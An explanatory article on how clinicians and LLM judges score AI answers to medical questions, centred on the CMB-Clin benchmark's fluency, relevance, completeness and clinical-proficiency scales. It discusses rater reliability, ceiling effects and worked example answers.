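# How clinicians rate AI answers to medical questions: scales for fluency, relevance, completeness and clinical proficiency

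## What a clinician does when grading a written answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical questions in ordinary prose. To evaluate these answers, researchers often ask doctors, nurses or midwives to read each one and score it, usually from 1 to 5, on several qualities, called criteria. CMB-Clin, a Chinese benchmark that tests language models on clinical cases, has four criteria: fluency, relevance, completeness and clinical proficiency, which is the medical quality of the answer. Other studies use accuracy, safety or clarity. Researchers then combine the scores to argue that one model is better than another, or that a model is ready for some clinical task.

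### One rating, step by step

A rater is a person who scores answers, and several raters form a panel. The rater starts by reading the question. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) includes a case in which a patient writes that a deep wound from a fall is still swollen after a month and a half. The skin around it is red, and pressing it with a finger leaves a small pit that takes a long time to fill. The collection also includes a reply advising the patient to go to urgent care for antibiotics, because slow healing with redness and swelling suggests infection. A reply like this, which experts have written or approved, is called a reference answer, and raters can use it as a guide.

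Suppose a model replies with a paragraph about keeping the wound clean, resting and eating enough protein, and adds that most wounds heal with time. The rater compares it with the question, the reference answer if there is one, and what she knows from practice, then scores each criterion. She gives it a 5 for fluency because it is easy to read, and might give it a 4 for relevance because the advice is about wounds. But the answer leaves out infection and the need for a prompt visit. She may give it a 2 for completeness and a 1 or 2 for medical quality, because a patient who followed this advice would wait at home. Another doctor could defend a 3 for relevance because the patient did not ask about general wound care.

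Good doctors often reply differently to the same patient, and Yim and colleagues let their English-language raters, who were practising doctors, depart from the reference answers. For the Chinese-language sets, they used one rater, who had medical school training but was not in practice, and asked only whether each answer was factually consistent with the references. The English-language raters could therefore reward a correct answer that no reference contains, while the Chinese-language rater would have to mark it down.

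The scores form an ordinal scale, which means that a 4 is better than a 3, but the steps between scores may not be equal in size. For medical quality, the step from 2 to 1 may separate unhelpful advice from dangerous advice, while the step from 5 to 4 may be one missing detail. Many papers call any such scale a Likert scale, but in the original sense, a Likert item asks how far someone agrees with a statement. *A Proposed S.C.O.R.E. Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models* (Tan, Elangovan and colleagues, 2024) follows the original sense. Its raters choose from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on statements such as that the response is accurate and in line with clinical consensus. The term "Likert-type" also covers scales where 1 might mean very poor and 5 excellent. A score's anchor is the wording or example answer used to show raters what the score means. All of these are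 absolute ratings, because the rater scores each answer on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the rater would only say which of two answers is better.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared ChatGPT 5.5 with DeepSeek V3 at a hospital in Xi'an, using questions and cases about recovery after childbirth. Three experts in obstetrics or midwifery, each with more than 15 years of experience, first met to calibrate their scoring. They went over the definition of each criterion and discussed sample answers at different score levels. The researchers kept these samples out of the final data. They then removed the models' names and put the answers in random order, and each expert scored them alone. Each expert gave 3,780 scores over the study's three stages.

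For every answer and criterion, Zhao and colleagues took the median, the middle one of the three scores. That suits an ordinal scale, because a median of three depends only on order. But scores of 5, 5 and 2 give a median of 5, so if the expert who chose 2 was the only one to notice a dangerous dose, the final score doesn't reflect it. In the stage with real patients, 120 women each asked three related questions, and the experts gave one score per criterion to the three replies together. They did this because three questions from the same woman are not independent observations, but it means that two good replies can outweigh a bad one.

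### Why exam marks and word overlap are not enough

Multiple-choice exams are much cheaper to score, and current models do very well on them, partly because they can see the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions twice, once with the options and once without. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Random guessing accounts for part of the gap, since a model that could answer half the questions without options and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 63%. The other 19 points or so presumably come from recognising the right option or ruling out wrong ones. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a similar fall for diagnoses, from an average of 76.9% with options to 57.0% without. On a public set of dermatology cases, accuracy fell further, from 79.7% to 44.3%.

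Patients do not supply four options, so the open form is closer to real use, but it is harder to score. A computer can check a letter against a key, whereas a correct free-text answer can take many forms, as Nananukul and Kejriwal point out. Both comparisons still reduce an answer to right or wrong. A reply to the patient with the wound could correctly name infection but fail to say how soon to see a doctor.

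Researchers in machine translation and summarisation had long scored text by its overlap with a reference, and medical studies borrowed their measures. BLEU counts how many of the word sequences in the answer also occur in the reference. ROUGE counts how many of the reference's word sequences occur in the answer. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms count as similar. None of these measures checks whether the answer is medically correct. "There are signs of infection" and "there are no signs of infection" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of medical dialogue systems, warns that a summary with a high ROUGE score can omit critical negative findings or contain invented facts, and that two statements with the same clinical meaning can score very low.

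Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, common questions about eye disease, and good answers got low scores for word overlap. Average BLEU was 0.02 and average ROUGE-L (a version of ROUGE that looks for the longest shared sequence) was 0.24, on scales that run to 1. A senior ophthalmologist and a pharmacist gave average ratings of 5 for safety and 4.2 for agreement with clinical consensus. These high marks are weak evidence about GPT-4o because the questions were few and both raters had helped write the framework under test. One of the lower marks is more informative. An answer on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, got a 3 for consensus. It listed impaired colour vision and visual field defects among the common symptoms, which is not exactly wrong but not typical either, and counting shared words would not detect that.

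In a cleaner test, Yim and colleagues treated one doctor's answer to each wound question as if a model had written it and compared it with two other doctors' answers. In Chinese, the doctors' answers scored lower than GPT-4o's on ROUGE-L (0.23 against 0.50) but higher on the human score (0.975 against 0.66). In English, the ROUGE-L scores were nearly equal, and the doctors again led on the human score. GPT-4o had some advantage on ROUGE-L because its answers had three references to match and the doctors' had two, but that is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

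The newer alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that researchers prompt to score answers in place of a human rater. Nananukul and Kejriwal used one to mark their open answers, and an independent expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. Agreement is weaker on graded scales. In the English sets of Yim and colleagues, the better judges correlated at about 0.4 with doctors' overall ratings, against 0.15 to 0.20 for ROUGE-L. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, found that a jury of three models agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43 on an agreement measure with a maximum of 1). BERTScore reached 0.44. They had only 56 test items, though, and the margins of error are wide enough to reverse that order. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) likewise reports that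 strong judges came close to an individual physician's level of agreement. All of these studies judge the LLM by how well it matches human ratings, so an LLM judge can save clinicians time but can't show how good the clinicians' own ratings are.

### Reliability and validity

A score can be unreliable, meaning that another equally qualified expert would have given the same answer a different score. Researchers measure reliability with statistics such as kappa and the intraclass correlation. A score can also be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure the quality it is named after.

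A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose three doctors score two replies to the patient with the wound for completeness, and each of them, without noticing, goes by length. The longer reply fills a page with advice on diet, dressings and rest but never mentions infection. The shorter one says in two sentences that infection is likely and that a doctor should look at the wound today. All three doctors give the long reply a 5 and the short one a 2. Any agreement statistic will look excellent because their scores match, but they have measured length instead of completeness.

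Checking whether scores are valid, unlike calculating agreement, requires evidence from outside the scores. Zhao and colleagues collected some for readability by also asking the patients. The clinicians found DeepSeek's replies more readable than ChatGPT's, scoring them 4.60 and 4.02 on average. The women who had asked the questions saw no clear difference in how understandable the replies were (4.00 and 4.03). In another stage of the study, with other questions, a text-analysis tool rated DeepSeek's Chinese answers as harder, suited to readers aged about 15, compared with 13 or 14 for ChatGPT's. So a clinician's readability score may well measure something other than how easily a patient reads the text, perhaps how orderly it looks to a professional. The patients' scores cannot prove this, however, because they barely varied. All 120 women gave DeepSeek a 4 for understandability, and nearly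 all gave ChatGPT a 4 as well.

### How common the practice is, and how varied

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people scored models' answers. In the title, "reliability" refers to how far users can trust a model's answers, not to agreement between raters. They searched the literature from 2016 on, but no study from before 2023 qualified. Six were from 2023, 32 from 2024 and 33 from 2025 up to July. All but one tested ChatGPT.

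To see what the studies had measured, Yang and colleagues listed the name of every criterion and merged the rarer names into more common ones with similar meanings. This left six groups, which they call indicators. Each number in the table is the sum of their counts for clinical and public health studies, and one study can be counted several times.

| Indicator | What the studies meant by it (number of studies out of 71) |
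|---|---|
| Accuracy | factually correct (45); in line with guidelines (12); backed by sound sources (10); up to date (4) |
| Relevance | gives advice the reader can act on (20); answers the question asked (17); fits the person or situation (8) |
| Completeness | covers the essential parts (23); gives sufficient information (13); goes into detail (6) |
| Clarity | easy to understand (27); well organised (5) |
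| Safety | potential for harm (12); potential for confusion (6); gives warnings (1) |
| Consistency | stable when someone repeats the question (8); free of contradictions (6) |

Studies often used the same name for different qualities. A short answer that covers every essential point is complete under one study's definition but not detailed enough under another's. The meaning of "usefulness" varied most, and Yang and colleagues classified it as relevance, completeness or clarity depending on how each study defined it. Five studies gave no definitions. Readers therefore can't compare an average usefulness score of 4.2 in one paper with a 3.8 in another without checking the instructions each panel received.

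In the review, 47 of the 71 studies had five raters or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Some studies also asked clinicians to judge how comprehensible or empathetic an answer would be for patients, a mismatch like the one over readability in Xi'an. Five-point Likert scales were the most common format (24 studies), followed by scoring rubrics that researchers created for their own study (23). Other scales had from 3 to 12 points. Only two studies relied solely on an established, validated instrument. Several studies reported that raters interpreted the same criterion differently or had trouble telling neighbouring scores apart.

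In their review, Yang and colleagues included only studies in English, could not obtain 55 reports, and left out work that mainly aimed to select or optimise a model. They did not assess study quality or register a protocol in advance. The six indicators depend partly on their merging rule, and they had to use their own judgment where a study's definitions were unclear. Their sample is also a small part of the field. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies of language models up to September 2025, though 1,704 used exam-style tasks and many probably had no human raters. An earlier review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024), covered 142 studies with human evaluation, twice as many as Yang and colleagues did, and also found gaps in reliability. Another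 search could easily change the exact shares Yang and colleagues report, but the small panels and home-made scales are less likely to be an accident of the sample.

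## The four-criterion scale of the CMB-Clin benchmark

CMB-Clin also had a small panel and a scale of its own. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) released it in *CMB* as the clinical part of a larger Chinese medical benchmark. The other part, CMB-Exam, has 280,839 multiple-choice questions, while CMB-Clin has 208 open-ended questions based on 74 textbook cases. Wang and colleagues used Chinese sources because a translated English test can miss local practice.

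### The cases and the raters

Each case starts with a patient's history, examination and test results, followed by two or three questions on average. A sample case on the dataset page of FreedomIntelligence's *CMB* (2023) concerns a 49-year-old man with a painful lump in the right groin. The lump appeared three hours earlier, after a bowel movement, and the X-ray suggests a blocked bowel. The questions cover the diagnosis and the reasons for it, other conditions that could look similar, and the principles of treatment. According to the reference answers, a loop of bowel is trapped in a hernia and the man needs emergency surgery.

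The prompt for the second or third question includes the earlier questions and their reference answers. A model that would have missed the hernia is therefore given the correct diagnosis before it is asked about treatment. This stops one mistake from lowering several scores, but it makes the test easier than practice, where a wrong diagnosis usually leads to wrong treatment.

Wang and colleagues chose the four criteria on experts' advice. They had eleven models answer all 208 questions, drew 320 of the 2,288 answers at random (about 14%), and asked three raters "with professional medical knowledge" to score each one from 1 to 5 on each criterion. FreedomIntelligence, the research group behind the benchmark, thanks three doctors by name for the human evaluation. It lists a hospital for one of them and no specialties, although the cases range from hernias to heart surgery.

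The raters' screen showed the case, the earlier questions and answers, the current question, the model's answer and the reference answer. In the example Wang and colleagues reproduce, the question is how doctors protect the heart muscle during a valve operation. The reference answer gives three mechanisms: stopping the heart quickly, cooling it and supplying it with energy. The model's answer lists a lower metabolic rate, antioxidant and anti-inflammatory effects, and more stable cell membranes. Only the lower metabolic rate clearly overlaps with the reference. The raters had to decide for themselves whether the other points were correct additions, padding or mistakes.

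### The 20 score points

The doctors followed guidelines in Chinese. The English anchors paraphrased here come from a prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote for OpenAI's GPT-4, which they used as an LLM judge. They say GPT-4 followed the same guidelines as the experts, so the anchors should be close to what the doctors read.

| Score | Fluency | Relevance | Completeness | Clinical proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
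| 1 | Broken, unreadable fragments | Nothing to do with the question | Extremely incomplete | Plain language, "no medical terminology" |
| 2 | Mostly broken, with a few readable words | Some connection, but mostly off topic | "Almost incomplete", with limited information | Some medical knowledge, but not in depth |
| 3 | Moderately fluent, with a limited vocabulary | Relevant, but without focus or key details | Moderately complete, with some information | Moderately complex medical information, clearly expressed |
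| 4 | Mostly coherent on complex subjects | Highly relevant, covering the main aspects | Mostly complete, with most of the information | Solid grasp of terminology, with minor mistakes in detail |
| 5 | "Human-level fluency" | Directly relevant and precisely targeted | Fully complete, with all information | All the medical knowledge presented is correct |

The fourth criterion is called "proficiency in medicine" in English, but the label on the doctors' screen means roughly "professional quality of medical knowledge". A rater could take "professional" to mean either correct by professional standards or written the way professionals write. The scale's anchors allow both readings, because the lowest concerns vocabulary and the highest concerns correctness.

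All the anchors are general enough to fit any case, so they don't specify which details are essential for a trapped hernia or how serious a "minor" mistake may be. The rater has to judge this from the reference answer and her own knowledge. Some later scales explain more while staying general. *HealMed* (2026), which also uses an expert-verified reference answer, gives the top score for completeness even to an answer that omits some of the reference's details, as long as the question doesn't require them.

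### The doctors' scores

The doctors' average scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the ChatGPT they rated was GPT-3.5 and most of the other models were small Chinese systems from 2023.

| Model | Average | Fluency | Relevance | Completeness | Clinical proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.53 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 4.22 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4 | 4.52 | 4.88 | 4.61 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
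| Baichuan-13B-chat | 4.40 | 4.79 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.30 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 4.20 | 4.77 | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| HuatuoGPT | 4.02 | 4.70 | 3.89 | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| BianQue-2 | 3.67 | 4.44 | 3.50 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| ChatMed-Consult | 3.52 | 4.26 | 3.39 | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| MedicalGPT | 3.45 | 4.21 | 3.40 | 3.09 | 3.10 |
| DoctorGLM | 2.71 | 3.74 | 2.46 | 2.35 | 2.30 |
| Bentsao | 2.70 | 3.52 | 2.62 | 2.36 | 2.30 |
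| ChatGLM-Med | 2.26 | 2.92 | 2.23 | 1.98 | 1.92 |

Every model scored highest on fluency. The best eight scored lowest on completeness, and the other three on clinical proficiency. With 320 answers in total, or about 29 per model, the 0.01 difference between ChatGPT and GPT-4 is not meaningful, but the gap of more than two points between the top and bottom models is real.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor the dataset page gives any measure of agreement among the three doctors. Readers can't tell from the published averages how often the doctors disagreed, since an average of 3 could come from three scores of 3 or from a 1, a 3 and a 5.

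### How closely GPT-4 matched the doctors

GPT-4 received the same case material and reference answers as the doctors, and returned four scores without reasons. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93 between its ranking of the models and the doctors' ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. The published overall averages give a higher figure, about 0.99. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 swap places between the two rankings, each moving by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the standard formula for 11 models gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (11 × 120). Wang and colleagues may have combined the rankings for separate criteria, which differ more.

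Both figures are weak evidence that the judge scores single answers accurately, because the models' scores were far apart and averages hide most individual errors. Suppose a judge's score for each answer is typically wrong by one point, too high about as often as too low. Over 29 answers these errors largely cancel out, and the average is typically off by only about 0.2 (1 divided by the square root of 29). Such a judge could be wrong about most answers and still put the models in nearly the right order. It could also overlook a fatal dose and give that answer a 5 for clinical proficiency instead of a 1. The model's average would then rise by 4/29, or about 0.14, which is too little to change the rank of most models in the table.

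Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the models' results on CMB-Clin and on CMB-Exam, the benchmark's multiple-choice half. The two parts put the models in much the same order, even though marking the exam involves no judgment of free text.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's score for each of the 320 answers with the mean of the three doctors' scores. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was above 0.71 for each criterion and 0.84 for the average of the four. This is much better evidence than the ranking, but a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other (0.71 squared is about 0.5). The correlation would probably be lower among good answers alone, because the sample included many very poor answers, which are easy to tell from good ones.

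A correlation also doesn't show whether one judge is stricter than another. GPT-4 gave DoctorGLM an average of 4.74 for fluency, while the doctors gave it 3.74. GPT-4 was stricter on MedicalGPT's completeness, giving it 2.19 while the doctors gave it 3.09. GPT-4 seems to have scored every answer from each model and the doctors only a sample, but sampling is unlikely to explain gaps of about one point.

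The correlation of 0.71 between GPT-4's scores and the doctors' should also be compared with how well the doctors agreed with one another. It is about as high as could be expected if the doctors' scores correlated with each other at 0.6, but poor if they correlated at 0.95. Without this comparison, the study can't show that GPT-4 could replace one of the doctors as a rater.

More recent results for single answers are discouraging, at least for completeness. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), LLM judges scored answers that clinicians had labelled complete or incomplete. Each judge was measured by the probability that it would score a random complete answer above a random incomplete one; guessing would give 0.5. Excluding one method whose test was circular, the best judge, which used GPT-5 Mini, reached 0.66 on one set of answers and 0.56 on another. Stronger models now exist and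 may do better.

### The scale without the doctors

In January 2024, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 alone to score a newer group of models, repeating each evaluation three times. Yi-34B averaged 4.79, higher than either GPT-4 or the doctors had scored any model in the first group. GPT-4's scores were fairly stable across the three runs, but no doctor checked the newer answers. GPT-4 and the doctors may agree least on answers like these, since nearly all of them read well and the remaining faults are harder to spot.

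Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used the scale in the same way in *Aqulia-Med LLM*, which describes Aquila-Med, a medical model for Chinese and English. They copied the 20 score points almost word for word and had GPT-4 alone score the answers, both on CMB-Clin and on another set of Chinese medical dialogues.

They also used the four criteria in training. For each of about 9,000 prompts, GPT-4 wrote a new answer and then judged whether it or the original was better in fluency, relevance, completeness and proficiency. They then trained Aquila-Med to favour the preferred answers. Its scores for relevance, completeness and proficiency rose, which Zhao, Zeng and colleagues present as an improvement. It may well be one, but GPT-4 had written many of the candidate answers, chosen the preferred ones and marked the final test on the same criteria, so the scores might also have risen if the model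 had merely learned to write more like GPT-4.

### One case and five answers

In one CMB-Clin case, the patient has short bowel syndrome. People with this condition have lost so much of the small intestine, usually through surgery, that the rest can't absorb enough water and food. The benchmark's reference answer to a question about treatment has four parts.

The worked example here uses a four-part reference of its own, written from standard care rather than translated from the benchmark. It assumes that the patient had the operation recently and still has severe diarrhoea. The four parts are:

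1. nutrition, fluids and salts through a vein (parenteral nutrition);
2. drugs to slow the bowel and reduce stomach acid;
3. feeding through the gut (enteral nutrition), in small amounts at first and more as the bowel adapts, with less feeding through the vein to match;
4. surgery, including transplantation, if the bowel does not adapt or feeding through the vein causes serious problems.

All five answers are invented. No model wrote them, and no panel has scored them.

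- **Answer A** (technical, correct and full): "Start total parenteral nutrition and replace fluid and electrolyte losses. Give an antimotility agent and a proton-pump inhibitor. Once stool output stabilises, introduce continuous enteral nutrition at a low rate, advance it as the remnant bowel adapts, and wean parenteral nutrition accordingly. If adaptation fails or parenteral nutrition causes serious complications, assess for intestinal lengthening or transplantation."

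- **Answer B** (the same content in plain words): "For now, feed the patient through a vein, and replace the water and salts lost in the diarrhoea. Give one medicine to slow the gut and another to cut stomach acid. When the diarrhoea settles, start a slow, steady flow of liquid food into the gut. Give more as the remaining gut gets better at absorbing it, and cut back the feeding through the vein to match. If the gut does not recover enough, or feeding through the vein causes serious harm, ask surgeons whether they can lengthen the gut or transplant a new one."

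- **Answer C** (technical and fluent, with a dangerous error): "Discontinue parenteral nutrition and begin full-volume enteral nutrition today. Luminal nutrients stimulate adaptation of the remnant bowel, and removing the central venous catheter eliminates the risk of catheter-related infection. Replace electrolytes, and give an antimotility agent and a proton-pump inhibitor. If adaptation fails, assess for intestinal lengthening or transplantation."

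- **Answer D** (correct, but with only two of the four parts): "Start total parenteral nutrition and replace fluid and electrolyte losses. Give an antimotility agent and a proton-pump inhibitor."

- **Answer E** (a correct account of the disease, with no treatment): "Short bowel syndrome is a malabsorption disorder that usually follows extensive resection of the small intestine. The remaining bowel has too little absorptive surface, which leads to diarrhoea, dehydration, electrolyte disturbance and weight loss. Severity depends on the length of the remaining bowel and on whether the colon is intact."

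The error in Answer C is hard to spot because the reasons it gives are sound. Food in the gut does help the bowel adapt, and catheters in large veins do cause infections. But so soon after the operation, the patient can't absorb a full feed. The diarrhoea would get worse, and the patient would no longer have intravenous nutrition to fall back on. In its undated overview *Medical Evaluation Benchmarks*, FreedomIntelligence now writes that benchmarks "should not reward fluent medical-sounding text alone". A rater who reads Answer C quickly, with Answer B beside it, might reward it for its fluency alone.

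## Fluency and relevance

Fluency is the quality of an answer's language, regardless of its medical content. A fluent answer is grammatical, uses words as native speakers do and has no unfinished sentences. By this definition, the dangerous Answer C is just as fluent as the correct Answer A. Relevance means roughly that the answer's content keeps to the point. Researchers define both criteria in several ways, and the choice of definition can raise or lower the same answer's score by two points.

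### Fluency, readability, register and coherence

Many definitions of fluency cover more than the language itself. *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology* (Habibi, Rajai Firouzabadi and colleagues, 2025) defines a fluent answer as one that a reader can understand in one reading and that has a cohesive structure without repetition. In *HealMed*, experts rate the fluency of medical translations on grammar, naturalness and professional usage. The translation scale in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reserves its top score for elegant language in a "professional literature style".

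Readability is how easily a given reader can follow a text. A common estimate for English is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and *Evaluating and Validating Large Language Models for Health Education* (Ouyang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives above 60 as the recommended score for the general public. By a hand count, Answer A scores about 2 and Answer B about 71. Both have the same content and no language mistakes, so both deserve a 5 for fluency. The formula also can't detect bad language, because it only counts words, sentences and syllables. Shuffling the words within each sentence of Answer B would produce gibberish with the same score.

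Readability also depends on what the user asks for. In *Patient- and clinician-based evaluation of large language models for patient education*, ChatGPT-4o's answers about radiotherapy for prostate cancer had a Flesch score of 24. When the researchers asked for simpler language, the score rose to 44, but the answers were still hard to read.

Register is the level of formality and technical vocabulary. Answer A suits a colleague and Answer B suits a patient, but a writer can be fluent in both registers. Requiring a professional style makes sense for translations of professional texts, but if researchers used the same wording to rate replies to patients, Answer B could not get a 5. The CMB-Clin scale has a milder version of this problem, because its description of a score of 3 includes "limited vocabulary", which a strict rater might apply to plain words.

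*Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* reports separate scores for coherence and jargon. Meditron, a medical model, did badly on both, with 1.13 for coherence and 1.57 for jargon. A single fluency score would not have shown that it had problems with both structure and vocabulary.

An answer is coherent if its ideas follow from one another. A grammatical answer can still be incoherent, for example if it recommends feeding through the gut in the first line and rules it out in the third. On the CMB-Clin scale, a fluency score of 4 means "mostly coherent in expressing complex subjects", so a rater could reasonably take a point off for a muddled argument even when the grammar is correct.

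*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) treats grammar, fluency and coherence as separate qualities. The study used software and language models to score nine qualities of each answer in about 5,000 pairs of long answers to general questions, then calculated how well each quality predicted which answer people had preferred. Coherence had the largest weight, 0.59, while fluency had a weight of 0.09 and grammar's was slightly below zero. The questions were not specifically medical and no person scored the qualities, so the exact weights may not carry over to clinical answers. They do suggest that a rater who scores coherence but calls it fluency is measuring something that matters more to readers than grammar does.

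### The ceiling effect

A ceiling effect occurs when nearly all answers get the top score, so the scores no longer show which answers are better. The doctors in CMB-Clin gave ChatGPT an average of 4.93 out of 5 for fluency. Any score below 5 was at least one point lower, so at most 7% of ChatGPT's fluency scores can have been below 5. Fluency did separate the weak models of 2023 from the strong ones, since the lowest average was 2.92. But the averages of the best five models differed by at most 0.23 points on fluency, compared with 0.76 on relevance.

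The pattern was stronger when Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Seven of the nine general-purpose models averaged 4.90 or more for fluency but between 3.25 and 4.35 for completeness. The other two, Deepseek-llm-67B and Mixtral, had poor support for Chinese and averaged 4.78 and 2.53 for fluency. In a repeat of the test, DISC-MedLLM, a Chinese medical model, averaged 5.00 for fluency and 2.71 for completeness.

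Habibi and colleagues gave OpenBioLLM, a medical model, 25 difficult neurology cases and had two doctors rate its answers. Both doctors rated all 25 answers fluent, but only three answers had an accurate diagnosis. The fluency scale had only two levels, which makes a ceiling effect more likely, but a finer scale could have separated the answers only by differences that neither doctor thought worth marking down. In their discussion, Habibi and colleagues list fluency among the scores that correlated with accuracy, which can't be right because the fluency scores didn't vary.

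Ouyang and colleagues provide the best counterexample. Five specialists in children's orthopaedics rated four models' answers to 16 questions about developmental dysplasia of the hip, a condition in which a baby's hip joint does not form properly. The median total for fluency, out of 80, was 72.67 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 65.67 for Copilot, or about 4.5 and 4.1 per question. This gap is wider than the largest one they report for accuracy. The prompt had asked for simple language and everyday examples, so the specialists may have rewarded text that parents would find easy to understand. The models also date from early 2025.

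A five-point fluency scale probably no longer distinguishes much between the strongest models of 2026, at least in English and Chinese. In *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured readability instead of fluency. They asked five models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, 30 questions in Chinese about pectus excavatum, or sunken chest. Readability did separate Qwen 3.7 from the rest, with only 23% of its answers at primary-school level, compared with 67% to 87% for the others.

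### Whether to keep fluency, and who should rate it

Fluency scales are most worth keeping for languages that models handle badly. In *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate medical questions and answers into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste with few digital texts. A professional translator also translated a sample of 50 question-answer pairs, and two native-speaking health professionals rated both versions without knowing which was which. The human translations scored higher for both medical accuracy and fluency, averaging 4.43 against 4.02 for the model's. Fluency ratings could therefore still distinguish the two versions, although newer models may do better and translating is a different task from answering questions.

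Fluency scores can also bunch near the top of the scale because of the rater. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), 23 native speakers and two LLM judges rated three models' answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The LLM judges gave nearly every answer close to the top score for "clarity & fluency" and the other criteria. The native speakers gave lower and more varied scores, and marked answers down for weaknesses in the language that the LLM judges tended to overlook. A near-perfect fluency average from an LLM judge is therefore poor evidence that native speakers would find nothing wrong.

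The native speakers, who were not medical experts, told Hamna and colleagues that accuracy was hard to assess but that they felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. Their confidence doesn't prove that they were right, but judging grammar and natural wording clearly depends more on command of the language than on medical training. Clinicians are useful for the narrower job of checking that the medical terms are the ones professionals use, which matters most in translation and in languages with little medical writing. Having specialists rate the fluency of ordinary English or Chinese answers wastes their time, because these answers usually score 5.

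A low fluency score can also be a sign of truncation, where an answer stops mid-sentence because the model has reached a length limit. Wang and colleagues, for example, set a limit of 512 tokens, or pieces of words, to avoid overlong exam answers. One rater might take points off a truncated answer for fluency, another for completeness and a third for both. Software can find most truncated answers by checking whether the model reached the limit. Researchers can then raise the limit and rerun the question, unless users of the real product would face the same limit.

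If the answers are for patients, understandability is a better criterion than fluency, and patients are better placed than doctors to judge it. But patients' ratings of understandability also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rating answers about weight-loss surgery gave the language model an average of 4.8 for clarity and the physicians 4.6, while the averages for completeness were 4.5 and 3.4. The women in Xi'an nearly all gave both models a 4 for understandability, so their ratings differed even less.

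Testing what readers have understood avoids this problem. In the second part of their study, Ouyang and colleagues gave 127 parents and other carers a ten-question test on hip dysplasia. Those who had learned to use language models averaged 7.87 just after the training, 0.71 standard deviations above those who had read web pages. The first group also had personal instruction and practice, so the result doesn't show that the models' text was clearer. The same kind of test could compare two answers directly if each group read only one of them. For the patient with the wound, for example, researchers could ask readers what they would do next and how soon.

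Answers meant for doctors, as in CMB-Clin, don't need to be understandable to patients. For strong models, a yes-or-no check for broken or unnatural language would be enough, but the full fluency scale is worth keeping for weaker models and less common languages. One argument for keeping it everywhere is that fluent prose may raise a rater's scores for other criteria, and a separate fluency score might reduce this effect, though a rater could just as easily reward fluency twice.

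### Three meanings of relevance

The loosest definition of relevance requires only that an answer address the question. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) used this definition in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, where people with higher degrees in medicine or healthcare rated explanations of 30 exam-style questions. GPT-4 averaged 4.61 for relevance and 3.35 for completeness, while PaLM 2, an older Google model, averaged 4.53 and 2.67. Even weak models usually stay on the subject, so relevance scores under this definition also cluster near the top of the scale.

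Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition of relevance, under which an answer must directly address the question "while avoiding unnecessary, redundant, or unrelated information". On their six-point scale, a 6 means that all the content addresses the question, a 4 that some of it is unnecessary, and a 3 that a substantial part is off topic. Six surgeons rated every answer for accuracy, completeness and relevance. All the averages were above 4.9, but the statistical evidence of a difference between models was strongest for relevance. Most of that difference came from Qwen, which scored 4.94, while the other four models scored between about 5.3 and 5.4.

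The surgeons also agreed more closely on relevance, with an intraclass correlation of 0.69 for their average scores, compared with 0.55 for accuracy and 0.52 for completeness. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. A real difference would be plausible, though, because raters can see surplus text on the page but can notice an omission only if they know what should have been there.

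In the third version, an answer is relevant if it meets the need behind the question. Hamna and colleagues use a similar joint criterion, "helpfulness & relevance", under which an answer should address the question and provide useful information. The health organisations that advised them said users often leave out important details, so a good reply should first ask for those details. A rater who looks only for a direct answer might mark such a reply down.

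The three versions treat unrequested safety advice differently. In one question Hamna and colleagues collected, a person with diabetes who does not feel like taking medication asks how to keep the disease in check without it. Suppose one reply gives correct advice on food, exercise and weight. A second gives the same advice, then warns the person not to stop any prescribed medicine without talking to a doctor, and lists signs of high blood sugar. The table shows how a rater might score the two replies from 1 to 5.

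| Meaning of relevance | Lifestyle advice only | Same advice with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question asked | 5 | 5 |
| Selects important content and avoids surplus | 5 | 4 |
| Meets the underlying need | 3 | 5 |

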